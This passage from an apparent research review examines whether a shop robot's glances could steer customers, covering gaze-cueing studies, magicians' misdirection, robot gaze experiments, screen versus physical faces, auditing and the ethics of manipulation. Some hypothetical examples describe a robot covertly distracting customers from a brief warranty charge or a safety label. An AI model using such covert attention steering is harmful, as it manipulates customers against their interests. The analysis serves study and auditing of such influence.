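| Experiment | People | Gaze-cueing effect | Liking, cue toward object | Liking, cue away |
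| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, face | 24 | 9 | 4.74 | 4.59 |
| Original, arrow | 24 | 16 | 4.88 | 4.89 |
| Replication, face | 98 | 27 | 4.75 | 4.75 |

In the replication, the gaze shifted attention strongly but had almost no effect on liking. The most plausible values for the difference in liking were between −0.08 and 0.10 points, which excludes the original 0.15. Tipples and Pecchinenda estimate that an experiment would need at least 3,000 people to detect an effect as small as theirs. The procedure differed in minor ways from the original. For example, people typed their ratings instead of saying them aloud, but it isn't obvious why that would remove the effect.

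An analysis that compared objects instead of people gave a somewhat larger difference of 0.09 points, but the true difference could still be zero. The effect could also be real in some circumstances. Tipples and Pecchinenda review smaller studies that found the effect when faces smiled but not when they looked disgusted, and others in which trustworthy faces had more influence. In another, people rated an object higher when the face looked at the viewer, then at the object, and then back at the viewer, which a shop robot could easily do. *Only your eyes tell me what you like* reports that people preferred letters and numbers that a face had looked at, but Tipples and Pecchinenda note that pointing hands didn't have this effect in the same study.

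Not every study has found this effect. One found it when several faces looked at an object but not when a single face did. A more recent series of experiments used faces as the objects, and pooled results from 214 people showed no reliable effect of another face's gaze on how much people liked or trusted the faces it looked at. Mitsuda and Masaki found that masked gazes did raise people's ratings, but they tested only 32 students, so their result needs a replication with about as many people as the pooled experiments.

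Even if the effect exists, it probably doesn't come from the shift of attention. The arrow shifted attention without changing liking, and in the original experiment the people whose attention shifted most were not the ones whose ratings changed most. Bayliss and colleagues think people treat a gaze as a sign that someone likes the object. A customer who responded to the robot this way would be taking its glance as a recommendation, possibly without realising it.

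### Hiding something by looking away from it

A shop might also want customers not to notice something, such as a scratch on the expensive pan. Magicians have long used their gaze for this purpose. Kuhn, Tatler and Cole (2009), in *You look where I look!*, designed a trick in which the magician dropped a lighter while moving the other arm to distract people. The magician watched the moving arm in one version and the falling lighter in the other. When the magician watched the arm, people were less likely to notice the drop and spent less time looking at the hand that dropped the lighter.

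This shows that where the magician looks affects whether people notice the drop, but not that looking away hides it. A magician who watches the lighter fall reveals the drop, which may explain part of the difference between the versions.

Hergovich and Oberfichtner (2016), in *Magic and Misdirection*, solved this problem by adding a neutral version. They showed each of 120 people one of five versions of a video of a trick in which a ball is visible for a fraction of a second as it goes into a cup. The performer glanced to the side, made eye contact, showed an eye-catching object off to the side, combined that object with a glance, or did none of these. All four kinds of misdirection, including the glance alone, made people more likely to miss the ball.

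Two earlier studies found that tricks with a coin and with cups and balls worked just as well when a black rectangle covered the magician's face, which suggested that the face doesn't matter. But the performer didn't use a sideways glance to mislead people in either trick. Hergovich and Oberfichtner also argue that a large black rectangle could itself affect where people attend.

Warning people doesn't necessarily stop them from following someone's gaze. In *Don't look now*, Tatler and Kuhn recorded the eye movements of people watching a magician in person. Half knew in advance that they would see a trick, but they still followed the magician's gaze. Having seen the trick before helps much more. In an experiment that Hergovich and Oberfichtner describe, a magician made a cigarette vanish by dropping it in full view. Only 2 of 20 people worked out the trick the first time, but all 20 did the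 second time.

Where people look doesn't reliably show what they notice. Kuhn and Findlay found that for some people, whether they saw the secret event didn't depend on where they were looking when it happened. In another trick, the magician made eye contact and asked a question while a playing card visibly changed colour. Most people missed the change, and those looking at the card were no more likely to notice it. Even if the robot's cameras recorded a customer looking at the scratch, that wouldn't prove the customer had seen it.

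But a scratch or a price tag stays there, so the customer can look again, or pick up the pan and turn it over. A robot's gaze would be better at distracting the customer from something brief, such as a warranty charge that appears on the till screen for a moment while the robot looks them in the eye and asks whether they need a bag.

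## What a robot's gaze has been shown to change in people's behaviour

A faster key press shows that attention moved, but what matters for the shop is what the customer does next. In several experiments, people have played games with a robot, followed its instructions or taken objects from it while researchers varied where it looked. How far each result applies to the shop depends on whether the gaze carried useful information, whether people followed it knowingly, and whether following it benefited them.

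### A robot that gave away its answer

Mutlu, Yamaoka and colleagues (2009), in *Nonverbal Leakage in Robots*, tested a glance much like the one in the shop. They first filmed two pairs of people playing a guessing game. One player secretly picked one of 14 everyday objects on a table, and the other asked yes-or-no questions to identify it. The pickers often glanced at their object just before answering, apparently to check the answer.

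Mutlu and colleagues then gave this habit to two robots: Robovie, which has a simple, stylised face, and Geminoid, an android that looks very much like a person. Each of 26 students played eight rounds with one of the robots, and the robot always picked the object. In four of the rounds, it glanced at its object before two of its first three answers. Its gaze rested on the object for 400 milliseconds, and the whole movement took 1.2 seconds. In the other four rounds, the robot waited just as long before answering but didn't glance.

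The students needed fewer questions (p = 0.04) and less time (p = 0.02) when the robot glanced, though both results were only narrowly statistically significant. Judging from the test on time, a student who played one round with the glances and one without would be quicker with them about 59 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance.

After the game, the students listed the cues they had used to identify the object. Fewer mentioned the glances with Geminoid than with Robovie. If 13 students played with each robot, the reported test statistic corresponds to 3 students with Geminoid and 10 with Robovie, half of all 26. Yet the glances reliably saved time only with Geminoid, and students who mentioned them did not perform differently from those who didn't. Mutlu and colleagues conclude that people read such glances automatically and unconsciously. If they are right, this result comes closest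 to the worry about the shop, because the glances were in plain view and changed what people did without their knowing why.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The difference between the two robots' effects could easily be due to chance, and twenty-six students are too few to show that noticing the glances made no difference. The students were also asked an open question about useful cues, so their answers partly reflect what they thought was significant. Several said they had seen Robovie's glances but hadn't taken them as a sign of what it had in mind, and others may have used a glance without thinking to mention it.

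The glances helped only students who owned pets. Mutlu and colleagues suggest that living with an animal makes people more sensitive to nonverbal behaviour. But they also tested whether gender mattered, and a pattern like this in a small group needs replication.

In a follow-up, 12 other people tried to name the object that a robot or a person was glancing at. They were right 32% of the time with Robovie, 40% with Geminoid and 37.5% with the person, compared with 7% expected from guessing. So a glance helped people narrow the choice, but they usually still named the wrong object. That is enough to help someone who can also ask questions, but a customer might well think the robot was looking at a neighbouring pan.

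The robot always glanced at the right object, so following its gaze helped the students. They might have done worse if it had glanced at a wrong one, but this experiment didn't test that.

### When the robot looks at one thing and names another

In *Investigating joint attention mechanisms through spoken human–robot interaction*, Staudte and Crocker (2011) tested misleading gaze by showing people videos of a robot with no face, only a pair of cameras on a moving mount. In one scene, the robot stood behind a table that held a cylinder, a small pink pyramid and a large brown pyramid, among other objects. It said, in German, "The cylinder is taller than the pyramid that is pink." A second before it said "pyramid", its cameras were pointing at either the pink pyramid or the brown one. In a neutral version, it looked briefly at the scene before speaking and then faced the viewer.

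In the first experiment, 48 people judged as quickly as they could whether each statement was true. They could do this from the words alone, and in just 55.5% of trials the robot looked at the object it then named. The table shows how many milliseconds longer people took than when the robot looked at the pyramid it named, as estimated by Staudte and Crocker's statistical model.

| Statement | Neutral gaze | Gaze at the other pyramid |
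| --- | --- | --- |
| True | 152 | 343 |
| False | 156 | 204 |

Matching gaze clearly helped people. Misleading gaze slowed them by about 190 milliseconds compared with neutral gaze when the statement was true, but the difference was not reliable across all statements, so it is less certain that misleading gaze did harm. People looked where the cameras pointed but rarely looked back at the cameras, so they must have followed the movement mostly with their peripheral vision.

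In the second experiment, another 36 people corrected the robot's mistakes aloud, with no time pressure. If the robot wrongly said that the cylinder was taller than the brown pyramid, they could change "taller" to "shorter" or "brown" to "pink". They kept the brown pyramid about two-thirds of the time when the robot's gaze was neutral, and more often when the robot had looked at that pyramid.

People also "corrected" some statements that were true. When the robot described the pink pyramid accurately but looked at the brown one, they replaced its statement with one about the brown pyramid on 21 of 144 trials. They corrected a true statement on only 4 trials when the robot's gaze matched its statement and on 1 when its gaze was neutral. The 21 mistakes came from 14 people, so they weren't all made by one or two who misunderstood the task.

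In these cases, people were wrong about something the robot had told them clearly because they followed its gaze. The experiment doesn't show whether they knew the gaze had influenced them. A shop robot might truthfully say that the cheap pan is oven-safe while looking at the expensive one, and a few customers might leave believing that the expensive one is oven-safe.

Staudte and Crocker argue that a reflexive shift of attention can't explain the corrections, because people had plenty of time to look elsewhere. They think people took the gaze as a sign of what the robot meant to talk about. But they explain the 21 mistakes by saying that people were so focused on the brown pyramid that they probably never saw the pink one, which sounds more like captured attention. They also accept that other cues, such as arrows, might have similar effects. Both processes may be at work, so a customer could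 take the glance as a hint and also overlook the cheap pan.

*Speech and Gaze Conflicts in Collaborative Human-Robot Interactions* (Admoni, Datsikas and Scassellati, 2014) reports a more reassuring result from a simpler task. A toy robot called MyKeepon asked 22 people to press the button next to one of nine blocks, with instructions such as "Please pick the cube in the green zone." The robot turned toward the block it named, turned toward a different one, or stayed still, each on a third of trials.

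From the start of a trial, people took an average of 4,572 milliseconds to respond when the robot's gaze matched its speech, 4,814 when the two conflicted and 4,834 when the robot didn't move. People were about a quarter of a second faster with matching gaze than with no movement, and conflicting gaze didn't measurably slow them. They pressed the button for the block the robot had named on 99.7% of trials.

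Checking a comparison takes more thought than pressing a button, which may have given people time to recover from a misleading glance. Admoni and colleagues also point out that the robot looked up at the person before each glance, but not on the trials where it stayed still. If that look made people more alert, it could have hidden a small drop in performance caused by the conflicting gaze.

At least some people were aware of what the robot's gaze was doing. Participants kept getting faster during a run of nine trials where the gaze always matched, which suggests they were learning to use it. When asked afterwards whether the robot had done anything unusual, 6 of the 22 said it had deliberately misled them. Nine other people did the task with a human actor in the robot's place, and 5 of them said the same of her. One wrote, "She built up my trust and then betrayed me." People may be less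 likely to suspect trickery from a robot than from a person, but the groups were so small that the difference could be due to chance.

Clear instructions therefore seem to override a glance, at least when the task is easy. A customer in the shop would have no clear instruction to counter the glance, because a robot that describes both pans fairly doesn't say which one to pick.

### Gaze during a real conversation

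In these experiments, the robot used short sentences that the researchers had written in advance. Rüppel, Schreiter and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to an ordinary conversation in *Analysis of Mutual and Referential Human and Robot Gazes*. Ten people played a word association game with Nao as their partner, and a large language model generated what Nao said. The experimenter gave a clue such as "Colorful, 3", and the person and the robot discussed which three words on a board it might refer to.

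People took about the same time to look at a word after the robot proposed it, whether the robot mostly looked at them (1,383 milliseconds on average) or mostly at the board (1,378 milliseconds).

These times varied so much, with standard deviations of more than a second, that a study of ten people could not have detected even a fairly large effect. The robot also seems to have turned its head toward the board as a whole rather than the word it was proposing, so its gaze wouldn't have helped anyone find the word. Rüppel and colleagues add that people who had forgotten where a word was had to search for it, and that the head movements may have been too subtle to prompt a response. The result suggests that a robot gains little by facing the general area of an item, but leaves open whether a precise glance would help.

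People also spent most of their time looking at the board. Even in the last fifth of each of their own turns, when they might have wanted to see the robot's reaction, they looked at the robot only 21 to 27% of the time. A customer comparing pans might miss many of a robot's glances, unless they see its head move from the corner of their eye, as Staudte and Crocker's viewers did.

### Taking an object from a robot

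Researchers have also studied gaze during handovers, where it can show a person when and where to reach. For *Meet me where i'm gazing* (2014), Moon, Troniak and colleagues programmed a PR2, a humanoid robot, to hand people bottles of water, and found that humanlike gaze can improve the timing of the handover. Zheng, Moon and colleagues later ran two studies, reported in *Impacts of Robot Head Gaze on Robot-to-Human Handovers*, and found that people reached for the object earlier when the robot kept looking at the handover location.

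People did not reach earlier when the robot shifted its gaze between that place and their face, even though they felt they learned more about the timing from these shifts than from a steady gaze. They could all see the robot's head, and reaching earlier probably made the handover smoother, so the gaze that did lead them to reach earlier helped them whether or not they knew about its effect.

Handovers can also distract people from a robot's gaze, because people tend to watch the object. In *Deliberate Delays During Robot-to-Human Handovers Improve Compliance With Gaze Communication* (2014), Admoni, Dragan and colleagues had the robot hold on to the object until it had finished gazing. The delay drew people's attention back to the robot's head. More of them noticed the gaze and followed its suggestion, even when the suggestion was counterintuitive.

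In this case, awareness and influence increased together, the opposite of what we'd expect if a gaze worked best when people overlooked it. The delay itself may have had some influence, since a robot that won't let go of an object seems to want something. A shop robot could do the same by holding on to a pan for a moment while it looked at the matching lid. The customer would probably understand this as a suggestion and could turn it down.

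### Eye contact while someone is deciding

A robot might also affect a person's decision by looking at them. IIT's *When humans play with a humanoid robot, they delay their decisions* describes an experiment by Belkaid and colleagues (2021), in which 40 people played Chicken with iCub. Two simulated cars drive toward each other, and each player chooses to swerve or keep going. Before each move, the person had to look at the robot, which either made eye contact or looked away.

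The players took longer to decide when the robot looked them in the eye, even though its gaze was unrelated to the move it was going to make. IIT, the Italian research institute that ran the study, suggests that the players may have been thinking harder about what the robot would do, or working to ignore its gaze. They saw the robot's eyes but may not have realised that eye contact was slowing them down.

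Kompatsiari, Belkaid and colleagues (2022), in *Mutual gaze with a robot influences social decision-making*, analysed the delay with a drift-diffusion model, the kind used earlier for the two pans. They found that eye contact raised the threshold, so people needed more evidence before committing to a move. If eye contact moved the thresholds for the pans from ±1 to ±1.5, the extra look at the expensive pan would raise the chance of choosing it to 57% instead of 60%. A robot that stares at customers while they decide might therefore slightly weaken the effect of its own glances.

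In this experiment, eye contact slowed the players' decisions but wasn't shown to make them worse. Kompatsiari and colleagues report that the robot's gaze can also influence people's strategies and how sensitive they are to outcomes.

*Robot's Social Gaze Affects Conflict Resolution but not Conflict Adaptations* describes a clearer effect on what people choose. In an experiment by Schellen and colleagues, people decided whether to give iCub honest or deceptive feedback, and the robot then made or avoided eye contact. People were less likely to deceive the robot on the next trial if it had made eye contact. This was presumably due to social pressure rather than a shift of attention to one side. Whether people benefited from this influence depends on what they could have gained by lying.

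### Purchases and preferences

The evidence from shops is much weaker. *Service Robots in a Bakery Shop* (2022) reports a field study in which, while the robots were operating, about as many customers came as in comparable periods, but they bought more products or more expensive ones. Children seemed especially likely to put the breads that the robot recommended on their trays. But the study did not separate the effect of the robots' gaze from the effects of their speech and novelty. Only about a third of the passers-by who spoke to the robot talked with it about the bakery's products.

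Some studies of eye contact come closer to measuring a financial choice. *Project Spotlight*, a page from the robot maker Furhat Robotics, reports that eye contact from a robot adviser did not directly lead people to invest more, but it improved their opinion of the adviser. *Eye Contact Matters for Consumer Trust*, from the market research institute NIM, also reports that eye contact is important for trust in robot advisers. A shop robot could therefore use eye contact to win a customer's trust and then recommend the expensive pan. That could work, but it wouldn't depend on involuntary shifts of attention.

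Gaze can also put people off. In *Social robot persuasiveness based on gaze and proximity*, people watched videos of Nao in a retail setting, and the version in which the robot came close and used gaze was less popular.

In the closest test of preference, *Preschoolers attribute preferences in response to human but not robot gaze* (Manzi, 2026) found that young children used a person's gaze to work out what that person liked, but did not do the same with a robot's. Neither gaze significantly affected the children's own preferences. That lack of effect fits the failed replication of the gaze-liking effect with a human face, though adults might respond to a robot differently.

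Admoni, Datsikas and Scassellati cite the guessing game as evidence that a robot's gaze can lead people to favour certain objects over others. This claim goes further than the experiment, in which the students tried to identify the robot's choice and were not asked which object they liked or wanted.

None of these studies tested whether a robot's glance can get people to buy a product, vote for a candidate or prefer an option against their own interest, so this link appears to be untested. The closest evidence of harm comes from Staudte and Crocker's experiment, where people made mistaken corrections, and the cube-sorting game, where a usually accurate robot led people into errors when it looked the wrong way. People weren't choosing something for themselves in either task.

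A direct test would be fairly simple. A shop could offer two identical pans at different prices, have a robot describe them in the same words to everyone, and choose at random which one it glances at. An interviewer could then ask customers what had influenced them. Suppose the glance had as much effect as controlling how long people look, so that 54% of otherwise undecided customers took the pan it favoured. The shop would need about 1,200 such customers for an 80% chance of detecting the effect, or about 4,900 if only 52% took that pan. A chain with a hundred stores could reach 1,200 with a dozen undecided customers in each.

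## How a robot's gaze differs from cues on a screen

A shop could also try to steer customers' attention with an animated face on a screen beside the shelf. The face could glance at the expensive pan, and the screen would probably cost much less than a robot. Many of the gaze-cueing experiments described so far used a face on a screen, so such a face can almost certainly shift attention. But a screen and a solid head differ in where they can appear to look, how people behave around them, and how easily software can tell whether a cue worked.

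### The Mona Lisa effect

People who walk past the Mona Lisa often feel that her eyes follow them. Any picture of a face looking straight out can have this effect, and it limits where a face on a flat screen can appear to look. In *Taming Mona Lisa*, Al Moubayed, Edlund and Beskow (2012) explain that people treat a picture as a window into a separate space, and see that space as if they were standing directly in front of the window, wherever they really are. A face that looks straight out therefore seems to look at every viewer, and one that looks 30 degrees to the left seems to look 30 degrees to the left of every viewer.

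Suppose a screen in the shop shows a face, and the expensive pan is 20 degrees toward the window from the line straight out of the screen. One customer stands 10 degrees toward the door from that line. For this customer to see the face look at the pan, the software has to draw it looking 30 degrees toward the window. But a second customer, standing 10 degrees toward the window, will see the same face looking 40 degrees toward the window, well past the pan.

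A solid head should avoid this problem because it is in the same space as the customers. To test this, Al Moubayed and colleagues projected an animated face onto a model of a human head and later onto a flat board. Five people sat in an arc 1.8 metres away, with 26.5 degrees between neighbours. The eyes turned to one of 20 angles, and each person marked which of the five the face was looking at. They repeated the task until everyone had sat in every seat.

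If people can see where in the room the face is looking, the angle of its eyes should predict which seat they mark. If they see the gaze only in relation to themselves, the angle should instead predict how far the marked seat is from their own. The table shows how much of the variation in people's answers the angle explained in each case.

| Face | Which seat people marked | How far it was from their own seat |
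| --- | --- | --- |
| Flat board | 54% | 82% |
| Solid head | 88% | 37% |

People saw the solid head as looking at a place in the room and the flat face as looking in a direction relative to themselves. The seating plan made the two measures overlap, so the lower figure in each row is probably too high. When the flat face looked roughly straight ahead, people in all five seats felt that it was looking at them, whereas usually only one person felt this with the solid head.

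The sample was only five people, but the difference is large and fits the explanation. The illusion was also robust in other experiments. In one described by Hecht, Boyarskaya and Kitaoka (2014), a photographed person still seemed to look at the viewer when the monitor was turned by as much as 45 degrees.

The effect matters only when a face on a screen has to look at something in the room. If an online shop puts a face and a pan in the same picture, every viewer will see that the face is looking at the pan.

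Even then, software can get around it for one person at a time by tracking where they are and redrawing the eyes for that position. *Virtual Reflections on a Dynamic 2D Eye Model Improve Spatial Reference Identification* (2024) describes screen eyes that tracked the user's face. People could accurately judge which direction the eyes were looking, even though the mock-up head around them didn't move. How far away the eyes seem to be looking is less clear and needs more study. A screen could therefore direct one customer to a pan on the shelf, but not two customers standing apart at once.

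A solid head can do this for both, but only if its software has the pan's position. Al Moubayed and colleagues note that a solid head can't aim at anything without position data. It then does worse than a screen even at eye contact, because a flat face only has to look straight ahead. In a shop where the pans stay in the same place, someone could enter their positions by hand.

### iCub in the room and on a screen

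Kompatsiari and colleagues tested the physical iCub with a non-predictive gaze and detected a gaze-cueing effect only when the robot had made eye contact first. A 2024 study looked for the same pattern with iCub on a screen, in two experiments that varied the timing of events within a trial. The robot's gaze shifted attention in every condition, and eye contact made no detectable difference. The researchers concluded that eye contact has less impact from a flat image than from a robot in the room.

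The robot on the screen was not necessarily worse at directing attention. Unlike the physical robot's gaze, its gaze had an effect both with and without eye contact. *Robot Faces that Follow Gaze Facilitate Attentional Engagement and Increase Their Likeability* (Willemse, Marchesi and Wykowska, 2018) also reports a clear effect, from an earlier experiment with a picture of iCub's face. In it, 32 people identified a letter that appeared 300 milliseconds after the robot's eyes moved. They took 490 milliseconds when the robot had looked toward the letter and 511 when it had looked away. The 21-millisecond difference is slightly larger than the averages of 13 to 18 milliseconds from three studies with the physical robot.

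So a robot doesn't need a body to shift attention. A body may instead make eye contact matter more, though this rests on a comparison between experiments with different people and procedures. Kompatsiari and colleagues think that eye contact with the physical robot gave people more control over how they responded to its gaze, which could help customers. If a face on a screen doesn't have this effect, customers might find its misleading glances harder to correct for. Researchers could test this by showing the same people the same robot's counter-predictive gaze, both in person and on a screen.

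### Looking at a live person and at a video

A glance can't shift the attention of someone who doesn't see it, and people look at others much less in person than on a screen. Laidlaw, Foulsham and colleagues (2011), in *Potential social interactions are important to social attention*, recorded people's eye movements in a waiting room. According to Jarrett (2011), in *Out of the lab and into the waiting room*, twenty-six students wore eye trackers for what they thought was a navigation task. An experimenter then went to fetch some instructions, leaving them in the waiting room for two minutes. Half of them sat near a woman filling in a questionnaire, and the others saw her doing the same thing on a monitor.

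The students often looked at the woman on the monitor. When she was in the room, they looked at her no more than at a blank computer screen.

*Effects of emotional content on social inhibition of gaze* (Pasqualette and Kulke, 2023) reports a similar difference in 48 people. Participants spent 11.9% of their looking time on a person in a video, but only 1.6% on a person in the room. They also looked near the live person less often than near the person in the video, which suggests they weren't watching the live person from the corner of their eye to avoid staring. That evidence is weak, because someone can look near a person without paying attention to them.

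People may avoid looking at a stranger who could look back. In *Reduced Gaze Following and Attention to Heads*, Gregory, López and colleagues (2015) found that simply believing a scene is live can have a similar effect. They showed 71 people the same silent two-minute video of two women in a waiting room. Five times, one of the women turned her head and eyes toward something, such as the door. Some viewers knew it was a recording. Others thought it was a live webcam, and some of these also expected to meet the women afterwards.

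Viewers who knew they were watching a recording followed 36.8% of the women's looks with their own eyes. Those who thought they were watching live followed about 11%, whether or not they expected to meet the women. Gregory and colleagues had predicted that people would more often follow the gaze of someone they were about to meet.

Results from screen experiments may therefore not apply to shops. If customers treat a robot like a live stranger, they may look at it less than people look at a face on a screen, and follow its gaze less often. The 37% figure also comes from people who had nothing to do but watch.

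However, the women in the video weren't talking to the viewers. In *What Affects Social Attention?* (Freeth, Foulsham and Kingstone, 2013), an experimenter asked people questions in person or by video, and they looked at the experimenter frequently in both cases. It is normal to look at the other person once a conversation starts, so the avoidance probably matters most for a robot that tries to catch the eye of people walking past. It may not apply to robots at all, since none of these experiments used one and people may not think it rude to stare at a machine.

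### Steering the eyes on a screen

To steer attention well, a system would need to sense where someone is looking, pick a target, time a cue, measure the response and adjust the next cue. Software can already do most of this on a screen without a face.

Bailey, McNamara and colleagues (2009), in *Subtle Gaze Direction*, developed a way to draw people's eyes to one part of a picture without permanently changing it. It works like this:

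1. An eye tracker measures where on the picture the viewer is looking.
2. The software takes a target region away from that point, at the edge of the viewer's vision, where people see little detail.
3. The region flickers faintly for a short time.
4. The tracker measures the speed of the viewer's eyes, to detect when they start to jump toward the flicker. Such a jump is called a saccade.
5. The flicker stops during the jump. People take in very little while their eyes are moving quickly, so when their eyes arrive, they see an ordinary picture.

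If the eyes don't move, the software could try again, and if they do, it could go on to the next target.

The flicker works more like the brightening box in Posner's task than like a gaze, so it may be hard to ignore. It is also harder to notice than a robot's glance. A customer can see the robot turn its head, but the flicker stops before the viewer can look directly at it, though some viewers may still notice that something flickered.

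According to Bailey, McNamara and colleagues, in *Impact of subtle gaze direction on short-term spatial information recall*, viewers typically look at the target region within half a second of the start of the flicker. Their eyes usually land close enough to take in the target without moving again. But people can look at something without processing or remembering it. In another paper with the same title, Bailey, Costello and colleagues report that guiding people's eyes to parts of a picture helped them later recall more accurately how many targets there were and where they were. By contrast, viewers of Großekathöfer's everyday scenes remembered the gazed-at objects no better than the others.

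In *Subtle Gaze Guidance for Immersive Environments*, Grogorick, Stengel and colleagues (2017) adapted the flicker technique to virtual reality headsets, where it can guide a user's gaze in any direction, including behind them. The software adjusts the flicker's position and shape because people see poorly at the edge of their vision. Other researchers have used the technique on real objects in a controlled setting. A shop might one day use it on a shelf, but it would need to track each customer's eyes accurately as they moved around.

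### Steering with a robot

Researchers have built parts of the same loop for robots. Willemse and Wykowska (2019), in *In natural interaction with embodied robots, we prefer it when they follow our gaze*, had a physical iCub respond to where people looked. One trial went like this:

1. The participant, wearing eye-tracking glasses, looks at iCub. An object appears on a screen on either side of the robot.
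2. After a beep, the participant looks at whichever object they like.
3. The glasses send 100 measurements a second to a computer, which divides the participant's view into left, centre and right. Ten measurements on one side count as a choice.
4. iCub turns its head toward the same object or the other one. It starts to move after an average of 127 milliseconds.
5. When the participant looks back at iCub's face, the robot turns to face them again.

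The robot had two identities, "Jimmy", who followed the participant's gaze to an object in 80% of trials, and "Dylan", who did so in 20%. People looked back at Jimmy after 1,753 milliseconds when he had followed their gaze and 1,829 when he hadn't. With Dylan, following their gaze made no reliable difference. So the system could sense where people looked, act on it almost at once and measure how they responded. It didn't adjust how often it followed their gaze, because the researchers had fixed the percentages in advance.

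The experiment also shows how difficult it is to measure where people look. Willemse and Wykowska had to leave out 12 of the 37 participants, mostly because too few of their trials were usable. The eye tracker's own software couldn't identify the two screens, so they had to use another method to work out what people had looked at. In the similar experiment with a picture of iCub, participants rested their chins on a support in front of a single screen, and Willemse and colleagues could use the data from all 32.

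In *Toward an Attentive Robotic Architecture*, Lombardi, Maiettini and colleagues (2022) taught the iCub robot to detect eye contact using the camera in one of its eyes. The method works without eye-tracking glasses, which customers in a shop won't wear. The software finds 19 points on the person's face, including the outlines of the eyes, and a classifier uses them to decide whether the person is looking at the robot's eyes. In tests with people it had not trained on, the classifier was right 91% of the time. It made mistakes when people turned their bodies fully sideways but kept their faces toward the robot.

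This would help a shop robot time its glance, because it could wait until the customer was looking at its face. But the classifier only distinguishes eye contact from no eye contact. If the customer then looks away, the robot can't tell whether they are looking at the expensive pan, the cheap one or the door. A person at the next shelf or a camera above it could tell from where the customer reaches, but reaching comes much later than the shift of attention.

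Picking a target and moving toward it are further along. The controller by Hu and colleagues takes its target from a plain English sentence and updates the robot's movements 60 times a second. In a test on two-second clips, the positions of its neck and eye joints typically differed from recorded human movements by about 0.8 degrees, compared with nearly 8 degrees for the best controller with fixed rules. The test didn't measure how well the robot finds a target, because all the controllers received the correct one.

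The vision-language model that selects the robot's gaze target also determines what, if anything, the robot says. A shop could use one set of written instructions to make the robot describe both pans fairly but look at only one. However, the system has no explicit rule for when to shift its gaze during a conversation, and it doesn't adapt to the other person's gaze or expression. Hu and colleagues suggest adding both capabilities.

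*Perception Is All You Need* (Kadem, 2026) proposes a very different design that needs no control. The robot is made of cardboard, costs less than a dollar and has no camera, motor or power supply. Each eye is a hollow cone of card with a pupil painted at the deepest point. People are so used to faces that bulge outward that they tend to see a hollow one as bulging too. This mistake makes the eyes appear to turn and follow people as they walk past.

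Kadem expects the illusion to work best in ordinary lighting and from more than half a metre away, where it is harder to see that the eyes are hollow. The design still needs testing, and Kadem proposes a study with children aged 3 to 11. If it works, the robot will seem to make eye contact with everyone in front of it, as the Mona Lisa does, although the robot is a solid object. But a robot whose eyes seem to meet everyone's couldn't glance at a pan. It might hold customers' attention on itself, or prepare them for a cue from something else.

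### What kind of face the robot has

Commercial humanoids vary widely in their faces, and some have no face at all. A robot may have a smooth visor in place of eyes, eyes drawn on a flat screen, or eyeballs that turn.

Chaminade and Okka's experiments suggest that a robot with a visor could still direct people's attention by turning its head, though perhaps only to a shelf and not to a particular pan on it.

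If a robot's face is on a flat screen mounted on a moving head, customers could be unsure where it is looking. When the head turns 40 degrees toward the shelf but the eyes on the screen keep looking straight out, the Mona Lisa effect may make customers feel that the robot is still looking at them. Seeing the head move might break the illusion, since Al Moubayed and colleagues expect it to disappear when people see a face as part of the room. A designer could avoid the problem by moving the eyes on the screen as the head turns.

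Al Moubayed and colleagues recommend projecting an animated face onto a solid mask, which could sit on a motorised neck. A projected face would be lighter and quieter than a mechanical one, but the projector would have to be bright enough for the room. Unlike a motor, a projector could also show a gaze too brief for customers to see, though the evidence that people follow such gazes is weak.

### How the two compare

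A screen can reach far more people than a robot because a company can put the same animated face on millions of phones at little extra cost, while each store needs its own robot. The flicker technique is harder to spread because every viewer needs a good eye tracker. The robot's advantage is that it can direct people to real objects, and several customers can see it look at the same one.

A screen also directs attention more precisely. The flicker usually brings a viewer's eyes close to the target within half a second. A robot's glance is much vaguer. Better motors wouldn't necessarily help, since people in Mutlu and colleagues' follow-up had as much trouble reading a human's glances as a robot's. The robot can make up for this by moving closer to the pan, pointing at it or picking it up, but then the customer is more likely to take the movement as a recommendation.

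Either system could, in principle, learn which cues work on each person, but learning this from sales would be nearly impossible. Detecting a small effect takes more than a thousand choices, and one person buys far fewer pans than that. A company could instead pool the choices of all its customers, which a busy website could do much faster than a chain of shops. The company would then know which cue works best on average, or for a large group such as first-time buyers.

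Eye movements give much quicker feedback, because a system can check after every cue whether the person looked. This again favours the screen, where eye tracking works better. A robot could still learn simpler things during one conversation, such as how often a customer looks at its face, and use its glances only when the customer is looking.

It's usually easier to get away from a screen than from a robot. People can close a web page or put down a phone without offending anyone, though a headset fills their whole view until they take it off. A customer shopping for pans can walk away from a robot, but may feel rude looking away while it is talking to them. Even if they look down at the pans, they may notice the robot's head turning at the edge of their vision. They can avoid this by turning their back or asking the robot to stop.

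An auditor would find different kinds of evidence for a robot's gaze and for flicker on a screen. With the flicker technique, the auditor would have little evidence without the company's logs of the eye tracker's measurements and of when and where each flicker appeared. Someone watching over the viewer's shoulder might not notice anything useful, because the software times the flicker to that viewer's eyes.

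Anyone nearby can see a robot's glances, so a customer could film them with a phone, and the robot's software could record every target and movement. For a system like the one by Hu and colleagues, an auditor could also read the model's instructions on what to look at. An instruction to favour expensive pans would be strong evidence of intent. There might be no such instruction if the shop had trained the robot to increase sales and it had learned to favour those pans as a result.

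The auditor could then count glances. If a robot has no preference between two pans, it should look first at the expensive one in about half of its conversations. The chance that it would do so in all of ten conversations is about 1 in 1,000, and the chance that it would do so in at least 65 of 100 is less than 1 in 500. So an auditor could detect a biased gaze in an afternoon, long before anyone could detect its effect on sales. The shop might have an innocent explanation, such as that the robot describes the expensive pan first because it stands on the left. The auditor could test that by swapping the pans.

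## When steering by gaze is manipulation, and what consent can cover

An audit could show that a robot favours the expensive pan, but not whether the shop is doing anything wrong. People steer each other's attention with their eyes all day, mostly harmlessly. Philosophers disagree about what turns an influence into manipulation, and the differences between their accounts are easiest to see in particular cases. Here are three:

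1. The cup: a robot looks at the cup it is about to hand over, and the person reaches for it slightly sooner without knowing why.
2. The pan: the shop robot glances at the expensive pan because the shop earns more on it.
3. The label: a pan has a label warning that its coating gives off fumes if it overheats. When a customer picks up that pan, the robot looks away from the label to draw their attention elsewhere, because the shop doesn't want them to read it.

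### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define online manipulation in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. The definition is about online systems but extends easily to robots. By their test, which Klenk quotes in *(Online) Manipulation*, an influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting their decision.

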